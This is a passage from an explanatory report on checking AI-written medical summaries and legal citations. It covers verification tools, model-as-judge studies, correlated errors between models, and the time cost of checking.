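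The records supported most statements in these summaries, so a program could match the clinicians fairly often by approving everything. The clinicians' agreement with one another fell to 34% on short claims in model-written summaries that at least one of them judged "not supported". On summaries written by doctors, VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians was about 79%, even when the researchers merged the two negative labels. Those doctors had known things that were not in the available notes.

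VeriFact also treats the record as true, so it would approve a claim that repeats an old misdiagnosis. Like any program that starts from the claims in a draft, it can't find what the draft leaves out.

### Citation-checking software

Legal citations seem well suited to automatic checking, since they follow a fixed format and refer to published documents. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test from 1,000 excerpts of federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when lawyers rarely used language models. They planted errors in half of the excerpts by changing case names, page numbers and quoted words, inventing citations, and altering descriptions of what courts had decided. They also added 300 case descriptions written by language models.

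Some of the systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The table's last column shows how many of each system's warnings concerned a real error.

| System | Errors found | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 67% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, with search | 63% | 76% |

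Searching helped GPT-5 a great deal. With it, the model found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed decisions, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. The result for misdescribed decisions is encouraging because a simple database search can't catch those errors. But Liu and colleagues planted many of them, and real errors may be subtler.

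False warnings are a bigger problem than they appear in the table, because about a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error, far more than one would expect in an ordinary brief. At the same rates, in a brief with 5 bad citations out of 100, GPT-5 would find about 4 of the bad citations and raise about 38 false warnings, while Claude Code would find about 3 and raise about 6. These figures are rough because one citation can produce several warnings.

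Many false warnings came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup there did not find. Gemini flagged 66% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged fewer, 25%, because it more often looked elsewhere before deciding. A lawyer with a commercial database could quickly dismiss such a warning, but many people without a lawyer could not. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a case is still good law, so a checker that relied on it alone would approve the *Chevron* paragraph.

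GPT-5 took 15.3 steps per excerpt on average, although a typical excerpt had only two citations. In 29.5% of excerpts it reached the limit of 30 steps, sometimes after repeating the same failed search. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations. Still, the software found over ten mistakes that the lawyers had made in the original briefs, so it could help a careful lawyer too.

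### Models as judges

Another method is to have a language model grade a whole answer. Two medical studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about how well this works.

In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) studied a Mayo Clinic chatbot that answers patients' questions about their operations. Physicians reviewed 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients and judged 357 of the chatbot's responses incorrect. A model acting as judge caught 322 of these, or 90%. It also rejected 50 of the 928 responses that the physicians had accepted, most often because they were incomplete or not specific enough. Using four categories, the model and the physicians classified 93.1% of exchanges the same way.

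Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, had six models summarize the Russian-language records of 30 patients for radiologists. Eighteen radiologists and six judge models then assessed the summaries. One of the judge models had also written some of them. Agreement between the radiologists and the judges about hallucinations ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each figure compares just two sets of ratings, one judge's and the radiologists' joint verdict, unrelated ratings would average about 0.5 on this measure, so the judges may have done no better than chance.

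One AI judge approved a summary that said a patient abused alcohol, although this was not in his record. Another wrongly stated that the record contained no chest X-ray from April 2025. Borisov and colleagues advise against using such judges to look for hallucinations.

The two tasks were very different. The Mayo judge assessed single answers and could consult approved medical guidance. The researchers had refined its instructions on 132 practice questions before the test. The "incorrect" category included unhelpful answers and needless referrals to emergency services, which may be easier to recognize than one false detail. The Moscow judges were fairly small open models that compared summaries with records of 2,000 to 4,600 words, and they struggled particularly with numbers and dates.

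A hospital therefore can't assume that a judge will work just because a similar one worked elsewhere. Collaco and colleagues cite a study of answers for community health workers in which the best judge matched human evaluators on only four of 11 criteria. Evidence is also scarce. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) found 21 publications that met their criteria, but only five tested anything. A hospital would have to try the judge on its own cases first, with doctors grading the same answers.

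### When models make the same mistake

The Mayo judge and chatbot were the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. VeriFact also used one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write and judge the summaries. A model may overlook its own errors. A judge from another company seems safer, though different models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another set of questions, mostly with ten options, the study compared 349 models. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

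Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. This suggests that although better models make fewer mistakes, a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

The pattern also appears in law. In the Colombian test, models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among all 15 models did worse than the best single model. If most models have learned the same outdated rule, a vote only makes that rule look better established.

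Some apparent errors that models share are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that models sometimes agreed because the question was flawed. Flawed questions probably explain only part of the overlap in errors, which Kim, Garg and colleagues found across thousands of questions.

Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grader scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

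This is a serious problem for any check that relies on agreement between answers, including asking one model the same question twice or building an accuracy cue from three models. It should matter less when the second model reads the source. Any model might give septic shock as the reason for an intubation, but VeriFact's model had the nurses' notes to compare with that claim. It is therefore better to use a second model to compare a claim with its source than to have it judge the claim without the source, although two models can still misread the same passage.

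### How much error remains

Suppose that an AI system writes a text with 20 claims and that each has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is false is:

1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 46%

Junior clinicians who checked GPT-4o's medical information caught about 16% of errors. A check at that rate lowers the chance that a given claim is false from 3% to 2.52% (0.03 × 0.84), because 84% of errors remain. The table shows the effect of adding another check.

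| Checks | Chance that a given claim is still false | Chance of at least one false claim in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00% | 46% |
| Reader who catches 16% of errors | 2.52% | 40% |
| Reader, then a check that catches 80% of the rest | 0.50% | 10% |
| Reader, then a check that catches 40% of the rest | 1.51% | 26% |

The last row shows what happens if shared blind spots halve the second check's catch rate. For example, the reader and the checking model might both accept a wrong dose because it looks normal. The remaining risk is then more than two and a half times as high as with an 80% catch rate.

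The reader contributes very little. A check that caught 80% of errors would leave an 11% chance of a false claim on its own, compared with 10% if someone read the draft first. A hospital or law firm that wants fewer errors would gain much more from comparing the draft with the sources than from having another person read it.

An 80% catch rate is plausible for some tasks, since GPT-5 found 84% of the planted citation errors and the Mayo judge caught 90% of incorrect responses. The 3% error rate is only an illustration. GPT-4's clinical notes had hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, while a detector flagged 11.79% of the claims in Epic's hospital summaries. Errors tend to cluster, so fewer texts would contain one than if errors were spread evenly. These percentages all exclude omissions.

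### The cost of checking

Checking an AI draft can take more time than the draft saves. The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj calls this the "verification-value paradox". He argues that when lawyers save time by using AI, they have a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net benefit is often negligible. Ashoo makes much the same objection about medicine.

The clinicians who judged statements for VeriFact spent 1,618 hours making three judgements for each of 13,290 statements, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that rate, one clinician would need about 49 minutes to check a text with 20 claims. Many doctors could write a short summary in less time. However, these clinicians had never met the patients, and a doctor who knows the case would probably check faster.

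*Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers to background questions took 10 to 60 minutes per review. That seems modest compared with the work of a whole systematic review, which gathers and assesses all the research on a question.

The evidence on whether AI saves time on medical imaging reports is mixed. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies. In one from 2024, editing a model's draft of a report's conclusions took 18.3 seconds, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologists' baseline, and editors changed about twice as many words in the model's draft. These times cover only editing, so they don't show that writing without the model would have been faster. In another study,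 AI assistance shortened the reading of brain scans from 61 to 53 seconds. Huang and colleagues judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias, and the studies were too different to combine.

In law, models' output may need more checking even as the models improve. Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of ChatGPT to draft 92 legal documents each. The share of citations that were invented or attached to the wrong case fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% for the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer versions also included more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

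A lawyer who files an unchecked brief saves time, but the opposing lawyers and the judge's staff then have to find the errors. For people without a lawyer, the databases they need for checking can be expensive. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers may charge up to $100 per query. Canada, however, has a free national database of court decisions, and one Canadian tribunal described confirming that a case exists as "a simple search".

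### Matching the check to the stakes

Yuvaraj's objection is strongest when every claim needs the same full check. But users can focus on claims where an error would do the most harm or that are quick to check. A drug dose is both, since a wrong one can injure the patient and a doctor can look it up in a minute. A background remark about how common a disease is may need no check if nobody will act on it.

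Suppose only 5 of the 20 claims in a text could change the patient's treatment. At 2.4 minutes each, checking those five takes 12 minutes, compared with 49 for all 20. If the check catches 80% of errors, it reduces the chance that at least one of the five is false from 14% to 3%. The other 15 claims still have a 37% chance of containing at least one error, but those errors would not affect the treatment.

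A legal authority, like a suggested diagnosis, is often easier to check than to find. A lawyer might spend hours looking for a case on an unusual point but only a few minutes reading one an AI tool suggests. AI can therefore save a lot of time on such tasks even if the lawyer verifies every result.

Automated judges can help people decide which answers to check. Collaco and colleagues propose sending uncertain or risky answers to physicians and screening the rest automatically. In their study, physicians who read only the 372 responses that the judge rejected would have seen 29% of the exchanges and 90% of the incorrect responses. Of the 913 responses the judge accepted, 35 were incorrect, or nearly 4%. A clinic could estimate this error rate for its own system by having physicians also read a random sample of accepted answers.

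In a court filing, lawyers have to check every authority, but they can still save time by citing fewer cases.

Ranking claims by importance doesn't help with omissions, because a fact missing from the draft can't be ranked. In the bladder infection example, a doctor could check the dose, the guideline and the allergies and still miss the kidney problem. A short fixed checklist can cover the most dangerous gaps. For a prescription, it might include allergies, kidney function, pregnancy and current medicines, which the doctor looks up in the record whether or not the draft mentions them.
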